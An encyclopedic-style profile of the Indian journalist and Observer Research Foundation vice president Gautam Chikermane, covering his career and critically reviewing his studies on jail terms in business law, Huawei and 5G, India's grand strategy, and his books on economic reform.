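# Gautam Chikermane: from economic journalism to vice president of the Observer Research Foundation

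## What did Chikermane do before he joined a think tank?

Gautam Chikermane is an Indian writer and former business journalist who is now a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. ORF's profile, *Gautam Chikermane*, lists his research fields as economics, foreign policy and grand strategy, a state's long-term plan for combining its economic, military and diplomatic power. Before joining ORF, he reported, edited and wrote columns for Indian magazines and newspapers from 1992 to the end of 2012, mostly about business and money, then took a job at Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies.

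### The economy he reported on

Until 1991 an Indian company needed the government's permission to open a factory, expand it or change what it made. Critics called this system the licence raj ("raj" is Hindi for rule). It was based on a 1951 industries law and was meant to protect Indian industry, make the country self-reliant and reduce the differences between regions. A private firm might have to satisfy as many as 80 government agencies before it could produce anything. In 1991 India nearly ran out of foreign exchange, with reserves that covered about three weeks of imports. That July the government of Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao, with Manmohan Singh as finance minister, began to dismantle the system. The reforms ended most industrial licensing, cut tariffs, let the market set the value of the rupee, opened many sectors to foreign investors and freed interest rates and capital markets.

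Indian business journalism changed after the economy was liberalised in 1991. Under the licence raj, reporters had written mainly about the central government, its five-year plans, the annual budget and state-owned companies, according to viswabala (2021), a blog post about the veteran business journalist K T Jagannathan. Liberalisation brought far more private companies to write about and far more outlets to cover them. Newslaundry's *25 years after liberalisation, what's happened to Indian media?* (2016) describes a sudden spread of private television channels and hundreds of new print titles. Archana R D (2005), in *The business of business news*, counted four national business dailies and three business television channels that had opened within six months, in a market that had previously had one. The biggest of the dailies, The Economic Times, sold about 750,000 copies a day in the second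 half of 2007, according to audited figures published by Knowledge at Wharton.

### Magazines and newspapers, 1992 to 2012

Chikermane became a journalist in 1992, a year after India's economic reforms began. According to the fullest account of his posts, a short notice on the media trade site exchange4media titled *Gautam Chikermane quits Hindustan Times* (2013), he started as a trainee reporter at Business Today, a magazine about companies and management, and rose to special correspondent there. (By about 2008 the magazine had 416,000 readers, more than any of the three rivals Knowledge at Wharton compared it with.) His first book came out in 1997, towards the end of his time at Business Today.

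According to the same notice, he became executive editor of Outlook Money in March 1998. The magazine first appeared in July 1998 as Intelligent Investor and was renamed Outlook Money in November 2002, according to its *About Us* page. If exchange4media has the month right, Chikermane joined about four months before the launch and helped prepare the magazine.

The magazine depended on finding a new kind of reader. In Outlook Money's *The Silver Streak* (2023), the magazine's editor recalled that Indian families in the early 1990s kept their savings mostly in gold, property, fixed deposits and life insurance. Such savers had little need of a fortnightly guide, but the reforms gave them more options and a greater risk of choosing badly. According to the publisher's description in Readwhere's *Outlook Money*, the magazine was selling more than 100,000 copies an issue within a year. Although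 that figure comes from the publisher, the magazine's survival suggests that it did find readers.

Chikermane keeps an online archive of his articles, including his work there. In some he gave plain advice. Writing about where to invest in 2004, he contrasted a jet-setting technology chief executive of 26 with a history professor of 45 who is afraid of flying, to show that a good investment for one person may be a poor one for another. He also told readers not to mistake life insurance or gold jewellery for an investment. In other pieces he explained how the market was changing. In October 2003 he described how the bank of a decade earlier, a state-owned place to deposit a salary, had become an eager seller of loans, mutual funds and insurance.

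In an August 2003 column, Chikermane asked why small investors stayed away from mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares and bonds. Only 6 per cent of Indians used them, against 76 per cent who used banks. He cited a study by the capital-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi), and a research council, NCAER, which found that 44 per cent of household savings went into fixed deposits, 32 per cent into government-backed schemes such as provident funds, 11 per cent into insurance, 10 per cent into idle cash, and 3 per cent into shares, debentures and the Unit Trust of India, the old state-sponsored fund house. His explanation was that the government had for decades offered high, guaranteed, tax-favoured returns, so households had never learned to take risks. But returns on small savings had dropped by more than four percentage points in about four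 years, and a tax-free Reserve Bank bond that paid 6.5 per cent earned only 2.3 per cent after inflation. The argument shows why people should have looked elsewhere, but does less to show that mutual funds suited cautious savers, who could lose money in them.

In the autumn of 2001, while still at the magazine, Chikermane went to Hawaii as a Jefferson Fellow. The fellowship brings mid-career print and broadcast journalists to the East-West Center in Honolulu, which the US Congress founded in 1960, to study and hold discussions before travelling around the Asia-Pacific region or the United States. More than 350 journalists from 27 countries had taken part since 1967. His group was at the Center within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, and five of its members, from Sri Lanka, Fiji, Indonesia, Japan and India, accepted an invitation to write about how the attacks looked from their home countries.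 The Center published their work in October as *Terrorism and America* (Bhaskara, Chikermane et al., 2001).

In his essay, Chikermane asked why there should be an Indian angle at all if terrorism was an international problem, why the United States had discovered the problem only when the dead were mostly American, and what India stood to gain. He wrote that India had been among the first countries to offer help, probably in the hope of winning Washington over against Pakistan, but the United States then lifted sanctions on both countries and gave Pakistan large sums of money. He thought India was justified in feeling cheated, because Pakistan sponsored terrorism on Indian soil. He also included an American diplomat's warning that the two neighbours should stop treating every gain for one as a loss for the other, and pointed to France and Germany as old enemies who had managed it. He ended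 by asking what caused terrorism. He saw hope for Kashmir if a settlement in Palestine could end the violence, but none if terrorism was simply a route to power. The short essay settles very little, but it shows that he was already writing about foreign policy, later one of his research fields, while editing a personal-finance magazine.

He left Outlook Money in 2004 for the Financial Express, one of the four national business dailies on Archana R D's list, where he was again executive editor. After ten months he moved to the Indian Express, a general daily from the same newspaper group, and spent three years there as editor for special projects. For these later moves, exchange4media gives lengths of service but few dates. Counting back from his resignation in December 2012 suggests that he joined the Financial Express in the middle of 2004, the Indian Express in the spring of 2005 and his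 next paper, the Hindustan Times, in about April 2008. Outlook Money published a book review by him in late April 2004, which is consistent with his leaving in the middle of that year.

"Special projects" is a vague title, but his archive for 2007 includes both reporting and opinion. *How do you get a $13 trillion economy interested in a $1 trillion economy?* (2007) was a news story about a $20 million campaign to promote India, with quotations from the heads of Infosys and Bharti, two of the country's best-known companies. In January 2007, Chikermane wrote an opinion piece on the Tata Group's purchase of the steelmaker Corus, then the largest acquisition by an Indian company.

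He also continued to argue for small investors. In August 2007 Sebi proposed that people who bought mutual funds directly from the company managing them should no longer pay the "load", an upfront charge that went to a distributor as commission. The proposal alarmed the industry. Three days before the deadline for comments, Chikermane took the regulator's side and showed his readers what the load did to their savings. Someone who put 100,000 rupees into a share fund typically lost 2,250 rupees to the load (up to 6,000 for a newly launched fund), leaving 97,750 rupees invested. Over thirty years at 15 per cent a year, the full amount would grow to 6,621,177 rupees and the reduced amount to 6,472,201, a difference of 148,976. The arithmetic is right, but the difference is only 2.25 per cent of the larger sum, the same proportion as the original charge, and 15 per cent a year for three decades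 is an optimistic assumption. He also made a stronger argument that did not depend on these figures, asking why an investor who had no use for a distributor should have to pay one.

Chikermane was executive editor for business at the Hindustan Times, a large English-language daily. The paper's owners had already started a separate business daily, Mint, in partnership with The Wall Street Journal, so his pages were for the general reader. He told exchange4media that he had also written columns on political economy and global finance there, and a blog on religion. In April 2009 he covered the London summit of the G20, the group of large economies, where leaders agreed on a $1.1 trillion package to counter the worst downturn since the 1930s. He reported on the agreement and on Barack Obama's first meeting there with Manmohan Singh, then India's prime minister. Three days later, back in Delhi,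 he wrote that the six pledges in the summit's declaration would mostly benefit India, above all the promise not to raise new barriers to trade and investment, but warned that none of them was binding. He resigned in the second week of December 2012, after four years and eight months.

### Board seats and Reliance Industries

For a little over a year he did not work in a newsroom. He wrote a column for the business magazine Inc and sat on the board of the Financial Planning Standards Board India, which certifies financial planners. Rupa Publications' undated author page, *Gautam Chikermane*, lists three terms as a director there and one as vice chairman. He already knew the field, and in 2003 had interviewed the new chairman of the Association of Financial Planners, who was trying to persuade banks, insurers and regulators that financial planning was a profession.

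On 24 January 2013 he also joined the board of CARE India, a charity that works with women and girls in poor communities. He said in exchange4media's *Gautam Chikermane joins Care India* (2013) that his task was to guide the senior managers on governance and strategy, and he singled out the charity's work on women's health in some of the poorest districts. He kept the seat for years, and a Penguin India biography written after he had moved to ORF still lists it.

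In April 2014 Chikermane went from writing about large companies to working for one. Reliance Industries, which had made its money in oil refining and petrochemicals and was building a mobile network, Reliance Jio, hired him as new media director, in charge of its digital media. He said in exchange4media's *Gautam Chikermane joins Reliance Industries as New Media Director* (2014) that he had come to roll out "what I believe will be India's largest media platform", but he did not say what the platform would carry or when it would open.

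It is hard to establish what became of Chikermane's project. Within six weeks Reliance had taken a much quicker route into the media by buying an existing group. The company's list of press releases shows that on 29 May 2014 it announced the purchase of Network18, a television and internet group, through a body called the Independent Media Trust, which completed the takeover on 7 July. The deal may have made his project unnecessary or may have been part of the same plan; the dates alone don't show which. In April 2019 Reliance's mobile company launched JioNews, a website and app that merged its earlier services for news, magazines and newspapers and added live television, as Business Standard's *Reliance Jio launches news app for web, mobile users* reported. That sounds something like what he had promised five years before, but the report does not mention him, and he had left Reliance by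 then. His later biographies, including the one for the Delphi Forum, a conference at which he has spoken, give his title at Reliance but name no product.

### The move to ORF

Chikermane joined ORF after April 2014 and no later than July 2018, most likely in the second half of that period. He was at Reliance from April 2014, and his biography on the Rupa Publications page still lists him there. The biography calls him "also" the author of his 2014 book on the politician Arvind Kejriwal, and describes him as a writer on "faith and mythology" as well as money and power. It may therefore have been written for his next Rupa book, a 2016 title named after an episode in the Mahabharata, the Sanskrit epic. If so, he was probably still at Reliance in 2016. The earliest commentary under his name on ORF's profile page is dated 10 July 2018, and ORF published a book of his that year, which he probably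 began some time before. Reliance had supported ORF since its foundation in 1990 and was still one of its main funders, according to The Quint's *Jaishankar's son Dhruva joins ORF as head of US initiative*.

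## What has he done as vice president of ORF?

The Observer Research Foundation runs programmes on economic policy, security, energy, cities and India's neighbours, and has offices in Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai and branches for America and the Middle East. It says it began in 1990, when it brought economists and policymakers together to present an agenda for economic reform, and it describes its work as non-partisan and independent. Its best-known event is the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly conference on world politics that it has organised with India's Ministry of External Affairs since 2016.

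ORF's account does not mention a founder. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) reports that Dhirubhai Ambani, who built Reliance Industries, oversaw the think tank's beginnings. Ambani had been looking for a voice in public debate for some time. After the Indian Express accused Reliance in 1986 of manipulating its share price and evading duties, he set out to own a newspaper, according to The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019). His paper, the Observer of Business and Politics, began printing in December 1989, and within months he had put R.K. Mishra, an editor he trusted, in charge. Mishra also became ORF's first chairman.

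Reliance Industries is still ORF's largest Indian donor. In the year to March 2020, it gave 172 million of the 184 million rupees on ORF's published list of contributions from within India, or 93 per cent. Its share was 86 per cent in the year to March 2022, 55 per cent two years later and 61 per cent in the year to March 2025, when it gave 225 million of 370 million rupees. The share fell because other donors gave more, among them the foreign ministry and the Indian arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Nearly all the others pay for particular projects, whereas Reliance gives core funding and general grants.

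The list leaves out money from abroad, so Reliance's share of ORF's total income must be lower. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page records a two-year grant of $500,000 in 2024. Reliance's ties to ORF also go beyond donations. In May 2026 the company's charity, the Reliance Foundation (2026), announced a joint study with ORF of ten years of development work in 3,000 villages. None of this proves that Reliance shapes what ORF's researchers write, but Chikermane writes about business regulation and telecoms, where Reliance, his former employer, has a lot at stake.

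ORF describes his post by research field rather than duties. In December 2019 it gave his field as economic policy. His current ORF profile lists grand strategy first, then economics and foreign policy, and notes that he speaks to audiences around the world about India's rise. The change was gradual, as he was already writing about national security in 2019 and published one of his most detailed economic studies in 2022.

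### Jail terms in business law

A factory manager in India could go to prison for up to two years under the Factories Act of 1948 for failing to provide spittoons or paint the canteen. In *Jailed for Doing Business*, Chikermane and Agrawal (2022) set out to count every such provision in Indian business law. They defined a compliance as one separate duty that a law or rule places on a business, such as a filing, a register or an inspection. If failing to meet a compliance could lead to jail, they counted an imprisonment clause.

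The data came from TeamLease RegTech, which sells software for tracking regulatory compliance. Rishi Agrawal, the co-author, is its co-founder and chief executive (the Observer Research Foundation lists it under its earlier name, Avantis RegTech). Over seven years the company gathered laws and rules from ministries, regulators, municipalities and village councils. Fifty lawyers picked out the provisions that carried jail terms, and another team digitised them. The material was already public, but nobody had compiled it before. Chikermane and Agrawal warn that some rules may be missing, because governments do not put every change online.

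They found 1,536 laws that govern business and 69,233 compliances under them. Of these, 26,134, or 37.7 per cent, were imprisonment clauses. State law held 20,895 of the clauses and national law the other 5,239 (the study misprints this as 5,329 in one place). The authors sorted them into seven categories:

| Category | What it covers | Imprisonment clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Wages, hours, welfare, working conditions | 17,819 |
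| Industry-specific | Single sectors such as mining, medicines and banking | 4,179 |
| Commercial | Trade, packaging, weights and measures | 1,346 |
| Environment, health and safety | Pollution, hazardous waste, explosives | 1,179 |
| Finance and taxation | Direct and indirect taxes, customs | 929 |
| General | Rules for particular areas, such as municipalities | 435 |
| Secretarial | Company boards and corporate governance | 247 |

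About 87 per cent of the clauses carried prison terms of less than three years, and 207 carried more than ten. Five states had more than 1,000 clauses each, and four of them (Gujarat, Maharashtra, Karnataka and Tamil Nadu) were among India's largest economies. The lowest counts were in small states and territories. But larger economies did not always have more clauses. Punjab had the second-highest count but only the fifteenth-largest economy, and Goa had 971 clauses while Uttar Pradesh had 953, although Uttar Pradesh's economy was almost 23 times as large.

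Chikermane and Agrawal call the accumulated burden "regulatory cholesterol", meaning any state action that obstructs the flow of ideas, organisation, money and enterprise. A firm with more than 150 employees, they write, faces 500 to 900 compliance requirements, which cost it 1.2 to 1.8 million rupees a year. They think that many entrepreneurs stay small to avoid this, and that strict labour law will push others to replace workers with robots. One weakness of the definition is that it covers only how a rule obstructs business, so it does not distinguish a rule that prevents accidents from one that serves no purpose.

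The headline figure of 26,134 clauses is a poor measure of how often lawmakers chose prison as a penalty. The Factories Act, read with 58 sets of rules, accounts for 8,682 of them, a third of the total. Most of these come from a blanket provision that punishes any breach of the Act, or of the state rules made under it, with up to two years in prison. A state that writes longer factory rules therefore adds to the count without adding a penalty. The Karnataka rules alone produce 706 clauses. The blanket provision does support the study's criticism that the law treats a missing spittoon like a serious danger. The study correctly equates the two-year maximum with the penalty for causing death by negligence, but wrongly equates it with the penalty for sedition, which could be a life sentence.

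Some of the clauses punish serious offences, such as making chemical weapons, selling adulterated medicines and drug trafficking. The paper accepts that some offences deserve prison, and it defends the heavy penalties in parts of the rules on medical waste. It is more critical of labour law. It calls the Minimum Wages Act excessive both for jailing employers over registers and notices and for allowing up to six months in prison for failing to pay the minimum wage. A trade unionist could agree about the registers and still think that failing to pay the minimum wage should be a crime.

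A count of clauses also doesn't show how often anyone goes to jail. Chikermane and Agrawal give no figures for prosecutions or convictions, and they concede that a jail term for failing to display a summary of the Maternity Benefit Act is unlikely to be enforced. Their case rests more on the bribes an inspector can demand by threatening jail. A manager who cannot obey every rule has a reason to pay, and the possibility of prison raises the price. This is plausible, but their evidence is largely anecdotal.

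The most far-reaching of their ten recommendations is to end criminal penalties for all compliance procedures. They would keep prison for rare cases, give laws expiry dates ("sunset clauses"), set standards for legal drafting and have a committee in the Law Commission assess the effects of regulation. They propose making the changes through a single law. They also want the state to treat entrepreneurs with more dignity. They cite the Mahabharata and the Arthashastra, an old treatise on statecraft, to argue that ancient India punished businesses only with fines.

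Parliament has since moved in the same direction, through laws named Jan Vishwas, Hindi for "public trust". The Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 amended 183 provisions in 42 national laws, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Jan Vishwas Bill 2026*. In August 2025 the government introduced a second bill, covering 17 laws, including the Motor Vehicles Act and the Legal Metrology Act, on weights and measures, according to Dhariwal's *Select Committee Report Summary Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2025* (2026). Chikermane and Agrawal had counted 134 imprisonment clauses under one and 391 under the other. A parliamentary committee then recommended changes to 65 more laws, and the government withdrew the bill and introduced a larger one, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026* (2026). Parliament passed it on 2 April 2026. It amends 784 provisions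 in 79 laws and decriminalises 717 of them, according to News On AIR's *Rajya Sabha passes Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026* (2026), though PRS Legislative Research counts 80 laws.

A single provision in a statute can set the penalty for hundreds of the study's clauses, as in the Factories Act, so comparing 717 with 26,134 understates Parliament's progress. A large share of the clauses are in state law, but Parliament can still change the penalties for many of them because those penalties come from a national Act. The biggest change may come from four new labour codes, which replaced 29 national labour laws in November 2025. Chikermane and Agrawal had estimated that the codes would halve the number of imprisonment provisions in those laws.

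It is hard to tell how much the study contributed to any of this. The reform began before the study, which notes that the cabinet approved the removal of some criminal penalties from company law in March 2020. The complaint was also common. Passi's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* describes similar lapses, such as a missed deadline or a wrong entry in a register, that could "technically" lead to jail. The study's clearest contribution was to quantify the problem.

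### Huawei and the 5G network

Two years earlier, Chikermane had asked the Indian state to be much stricter with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In late 2019, India was deciding whether Huawei could supply its 5G mobile networks. Chikermane (2019) argued in *5G Infrastructure, Huawei's Techno-Economic Advantages and India's National Security Concerns* that India should keep all Chinese firms out of its critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would harm the country's security, economy or safety.

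He first argued that once cars, hospitals, power grids and stock exchanges depend on a 5G network, whoever controls its equipment could send false signals to vehicles or plant spyware in the financial system. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request their help. He argued that the two articles together turn a request into an order. He also quoted a Swedish law firm, Mannheimer Swartling, which concluded that the law could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

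Many countries bought from Huawei despite this law, and Chikermane listed Germany among them. He argued that India's position was different because China had nothing to gain from disabling Germany's infrastructure, but it saw India as a rival, supported Pakistan and shared a partly disputed 3,488-kilometre border with India. A mistake would also be hard to undo, because replacing a running network is expensive. Huawei's equipment was about 20 per cent cheaper than Ericsson's and Nokia's, but he thought the extra cost would be small when spread over two decades.

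Huawei denied all of it, saying that it belonged entirely to its employees, had never worked with Chinese intelligence and had never been asked to build a secret entrance ("backdoor") into its systems, and that critics were misreading the law. Chikermane quoted these denials at length but gave them little weight. His legal argument does not depend on Huawei lying, since a company that has never received such an order could still receive one in a crisis. The argument establishes a risk but does not show that Huawei has spied. His evidence of actual attacks was weaker. He relied on a Bloomberg report that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips in hardware used by almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon, both of which had firmly denied it.

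Chikermane himself raised the most awkward practical objection. Makers of 5G equipment buy parts worldwide, so Chinese components could reach India inside a product from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. He answered that a non-Chinese firm would do the final assembly and be accountable to a democratic legal system. That helps to establish who is to blame after an attack, but does less to prevent one. He also saw a use for Huawei as a "pricing watchdog", whose cheap offers forced its rivals to charge less. A ban makes this benefit hard to keep, because rivals have little reason to match the price of a company that cannot sell.

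He also proposed developing Indian equipment, testing it on the two state-owned telephone companies, and taking time over 5G, since India had neither the roads for driverless cars nor the infrastructure for smart cities. He suggested that the government charge operators less for radio spectrum, which would have saved money for every operator, including Reliance's mobile network, Jio. The paper's note on the author gives his ORF post and research field but not his earlier job at Reliance. ORF published the case against Huawei even though it had taken Chinese money. Huawei's Indian company gave it one million rupees in late 2016, and Singh (2020), in *ORF too got China fund*, reported another 17.6 million from the Chinese consulate in Kolkata in 2016 and 2017.

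India ended up close to the policy he wanted, without announcing a formal ban. In May 2021 the telecommunications department approved 5G trials with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and an Indian state research centre, but none from Chinese suppliers. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020, and 20 Indians had died. The clash probably influenced the decision more than any research paper did, although it also supported Chikermane's view that India's border with China made its case different from Germany's.

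### A grand strategy for India

The Huawei paper treated the purchase of telecoms equipment as a matter of economics, defence and diplomacy. In *India's Grand Strategy*, Chikermane (2024) called for the whole government to work this way. He used a standard scheme of ends, ways and means, in which a country decides on its highest goals, chooses the instruments to pursue them and finds the resources it needs. He thought India had never done this openly. He credited Prime Minister Narendra Modi with many of the pieces of such a strategy, such as sending vaccines to 101 countries and dealing with Washington and Moscow at the same time, but called them reactive and tactical.

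He thought the moment was right because India had met six conditions. It had the economic resources to finance its aims, the defence infrastructure to provide security, the political intent to pursue its own interest, the maturity to work with several great powers, the confidence to handle complex trade and investment relationships, and the administrative competence to deliver all this. The monograph gives no test for any of the six. Later in it, he makes a more cautious claim that is easier to defend, that four necessary conditions (security, economy, technology and resources) are within India's reach.

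Chikermane also made bold economic forecasts, expecting India's economy to grow from $4 trillion to $10 trillion by 2032 and $30 trillion by 2047. To reach $10 trillion by 2032, it would have to grow by about 12 per cent a year in dollar terms from 2024. His timetable extended to 2100 and the year 3000, by which time he hoped humankind would be united. His practical proposals were far more modest. He wanted the prime minister's office to take charge, the Cabinet Committee on Security to become a Cabinet Committee on Grand Strategy, and the government to set out its strategy within about a year.

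Unlike most writing on the subject, the monograph draws on ancient texts. Chikermane takes his central idea, dharma, from the Mahabharata, where the dying warrior Bhishma describes it as what helps all creatures grow, keeps them from injuring one another and upholds them. Bhishma also tells the king Yudhishthira that victory through war is the worst kind. Chikermane takes four methods of dealing with an opponent (conciliation, gifts, sowing dissension and force) from the Arthashastra, which he dates to about 300 BCE. Its author, Kautilya, advises a ruler to choose peace when peace and war promise the same gain, because war uses up troops and money. Chikermane concludes that India's strategy should be to pursue peace, prosperity and the good of the planet, and that a strong India would threaten nobody because it has no tradition of seeking dominance.

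The texts are less peaceful than this conclusion suggests. Kautilya's preference for peace is a calculation rather than a principle, since it applies only when war would bring no more. Chikermane's own examples of dharma in action from the Mahabharata include the killing of two rival kings and the crowning of Yudhishthira as emperor, which neighbouring kingdoms might well have seen as dominance. He also dates the war in the epic to 3137 BCE and its wisdom to five thousand years ago, whereas most historians think the text took shape between about 400 BCE and 400 CE.

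Chikermane quotes several scholars who doubt that grand strategy can do as much as he asks of it. Hal Brands, an American historian, wrote in 2014 that at best it gives policymakers a point of reference for bringing daily decisions closer to a country's lasting interests, and that expecting more would probably be unrealistic. On that view, a new cabinet committee might be useful, but a plan for the next thousand years would not. Nina Silove (2018) found that scholars use the term for three different things: a detailed plan, a set of guiding principles, or a pattern in how a state behaves. In her terms, Chikermane sees a promising pattern in what India has done under Modi and finds principles for it in the ancient texts, but there is still no detailed plan that ranks goals and assigns resources, and he leaves most of that work to the government.

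## What do his books argue about India's economic policy?

Chikermane sets out his view of Indian economic history most fully in *Reform Nation* (2022). He argues that the state kept India poor for more than four decades after independence in 1947, that the 1991 reforms began to repair the damage, and that later governments came to believe in changes the first reformers had made under pressure. He had covered much of the same ground in *70 Policies that Shaped India* (2018), a short reference book from ORF.

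His first book, *Five Decades of Decay*, came out in 1997, fifty years after independence. The five decades in the title include the first six years of the reforms that began in 1991, so he may not yet have seen that year as the turning point it became in his later books. This inference rests only on the title, however, and the text may be more favorable to the reformers.

### Seventy policies, 350 words each

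In *70 Policies*, Chikermane takes one law, institution or tax at a time and traces how it began and how it changed between 1947 and 2017. Each entry is about 350 words long. In a speech at the book's launch, ORF president Samir Saran (2018) counted 683 citations, nearly ten per entry.

ORF also published many of the entries individually on its website, credited to Chikermane and Guillermina French. Its *Indian Policymaking* page lists 25 of them. The earliest is about the Controller of Capital Issues (1947), whose permission companies needed to raise money by selling shares. Others cover the Planning Commission, the Institutes of Technology and the Public Provident Fund, the kind of tax-favoured scheme Chikermane had blamed in 2003 for keeping households away from mutual funds. Six have "nationalisation" in the title, covering Air India, life insurance, banks, coal mines, general insurance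 and failing textile mills. The book also covers recent measures such as Aadhaar, the national identity number, and the goods and services tax (GST), which replaced many national and state taxes in 2017.

ORF described the book as equally a tribute to these policies and a criticism of them. Few people would object to the technology institutes, but the entries on industry and tax offer less to admire. One entry's title includes the 1971 tax rate of 93.5 per cent, at which a taxpayer in the top bracket kept 6.5 rupees of every extra 100. Another covers the Industrial Policy Resolution of 1956, which reserved the future growth of 17 industries, including steel and coal, for the state. In the preface to *Reform Nation*, quoted at length in a review on the blog Keetabikeeda, Chikermane writes that the resolution "further choked the economy" and deprived it of jobs, wealth and economic freedom.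 A third entry covers the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969, which required large business groups to get permission to expand. *The Rewards of Ambition*, Open Magazine's review of the later book, sums up the case against that law: businesses did not become monopolies but stayed stunted, and industrialists learned to bend the rules and seek exemptions, which bred corruption.

The format makes the book easy to consult, but it hides how policies worked together. The Agricultural Prices Commission and the Food Corporation of India, both created in 1965, have separate entries although they belong to one system. The commission recommends a minimum support price for certain crops, and the corporation buys grain from farmers at that price. To judge whether the system was a good idea, a reader has to combine the two entries.

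Rajiv Kumar launched the book in August 2018. He was vice chairman of NITI Aayog, the government body that had replaced the Planning Commission three years earlier. The panel included Manish Tewari, a politician from the opposition Congress party, and Shamika Ravi, research director of Brookings India. Saran said the book was as political as it was economic. He took from it that India had broken with central planning in the 1990s but that a "socialist ethos" still kept it from fully embracing the market, and he wondered whether this simply reflected who Indians are. He was speaking for the publisher, and much of the speech is praise, but his reading raises a problem for *Reform Nation*, because if the old ethos was still strong in 2018, four years into Modi's government, conviction had not yet replaced it.

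### Who kept India poor?

Chikermane blames Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, for policies that kept India poor. He writes that Nehru's first industrial policy, in 1948, "laid the policy foundations for the next forty-three years of keeping India poor". According to Open Magazine's summary of his account, Nehru and his daughter Indira Gandhi treated business and wealth creation as evil. Her son Rajiv Gandhi had an instinct for reform and set up technology missions, but stopped well short of opening the economy. Chikermane is equally critical of Morarji Desai, who defeated Indira Gandhi in 1977, and calls his economy one "of the small, by the small, for the small".

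In *When economics defeated ideology in India and the three men behind it*, an extract from the book, Chikermane quotes Rakesh Mohan, an economist who helped to draft the 1991 industrial policy, to show what the licence raj meant for a single firm. An entrepreneur first asked the Ministry of Industry for approval in principle. The ministry's letter of intent usually committed the firm to replacing imported parts with Indian ones in stages. The firm needed a licence from the commerce ministry to import machinery, approval from a separate committee to bring in a foreign partner, and permission from the finance ministry to sell shares. It applied every year for licences to import materials, and a technical office had to certify that the materials were essential and that no Indian supplier made them. The entrepreneur applied for the industrial licence itself only when the plant was about to start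 production, and then turned to state-owned lenders for money.

It is harder to say how much of this was Nehru's doing. In 1944 and 1945 eight authors, among them the industrialists J.R.D. Tata and G.D. Birla, produced the Bombay Plan for the economy of an independent India. The first part called for production and growth, and the second for redistribution, with a large role for the state. Chikermane concedes that the plan supplied part of the "moral base" of Nehru's policies, but says that Nehru chose its worst ideas. This concession matters more than he allows, because if the country's leading businessmen were also willing to see the state direct the economy, Nehru was following a wide consensus, and another prime minister might have done much the same.

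The growth figures also suggest that 1948 to 1991 was not a period of unbroken failure. India's economy grew by about 4 per cent a year under Nehru, after barely 1 per cent in the last decades of British rule. Growth picked up again in the 1980s, before the reforms. Chikermane himself quotes a party note of February 1991 in which the Congress politician Pranab Mukherjee called the growth of that decade "very dynamic". These figures don't justify the licensing system, and South Korea did far better over the same years.

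### Constraint and conviction

The subtitle of *Reform Nation* is *From the Constraints of P.V. Narasimha Rao to the Convictions of Narendra Modi*. Chikermane told ThePrint that as the economy grew in scale and confidence, the constraints of Rao's time "turned into convictions for reforms under Prime Minister Narendra Modi". Rao did face constraints, because the country was running out of foreign exchange and Congress, with 244 seats in parliament, lacked a majority. The party was also devoted to the memory of Nehru and Indira Gandhi, and Rao's government praised them at length while abandoning their policies.

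The book's history of the ideas behind 1991 gives conviction more weight than its subtitle does. Chikermane credits three men with developing those ideas. Jairam Ramesh, a young Congress politician, proposed in a 1986 paper that the state let large companies grow and accept that five to eight producers might dominate a high-technology industry, but he wanted to liberalise one sector at a time. In June 1990 Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a government economist, sent the prime minister, V.P. Singh, a 34-page note that went much further. He wanted smaller deficits and subsidies, partial privatisation, the closure of state firms that could not survive, easier foreign investment and an end to import licensing for many products. In his 1991 note, Mukherjee promised to transform the economy but blamed state-owned companies rather than the policies behind them. Chikermane plainly prefers Ahluwalia and calls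 Mukherjee "a devoted statist".

Ahluwalia wrote a year before the reforms, so he did not need the crisis of 1991 to persuade him, and neither did four senior economists and officials. On 1 July 1991, those four urged India to accept the conditions the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was likely to set, whether or not the fund asked for them. They and Ahluwalia already believed in reform, and the crisis gave them the political opportunity they had lacked.

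Chikermane lists 69 reforms since 1991 in order of date, with about a page for each, from the end of the licence raj to demonetisation, the GST and digital payments. The publisher's description, on Rekhta Books' *Reform Nation* page, credits every government in the period with adding to them, though it counts five prime ministers when there were six. In this account, each government continued the reforms of the last, and Chikermane complains that today's Congress has disowned the process it started. The GST fits this pattern well. A Congress-led government proposed it in 2006 and Modi's government introduced it eleven years later, so it is also hard to credit to one leader's conviction. Chikermane tried to reach Manmohan Singh, who was prime minister for ten years of the period, but Singh's office did not reply.

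He also sees a shift in who drives the economy, from the state to entrepreneurs and "wealth creators". Kumaraswamy partly agrees in *A conversation about economic reform*, a review for Business Standard. He writes that the economy has become one "of the big, by the big, for the big", but that the compliance rules, controls and inspectors largely remain. Entrepreneurs may matter far more than they did in 1990, but the best evidence that these controls remain comes from Chikermane himself, who had counted the jail terms in business law for *Jailed for Doing Business* a few months earlier.

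Reviewers agreed that Chikermane had done his research but differed over how he used it. Financial Express (2022), a paper he had once helped to edit, found the book highly readable and especially useful to people who reached adulthood after the 1990s. Open Magazine thought the theme predictable but was impressed by the evidence and the documents he had tracked down, and said that nobody could dismiss him as just another critic of Nehru. Kumaraswamy, the most critical reviewer, suggested that the subtitle should start with Nehru because more than a third of the text is about industrial policy before 1991. He wanted the 69 reforms grouped by sector to show more clearly where reform had stalled. He also noted that Chikermane, though bold in criticising Nehru, blames the legal system inherited from the British for holding business back but says that repairing it is beyond the book's scope. He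 attributed much of the conclusion's optimism to Chikermane's "manifest faith in the current political leadership".

### The farm laws

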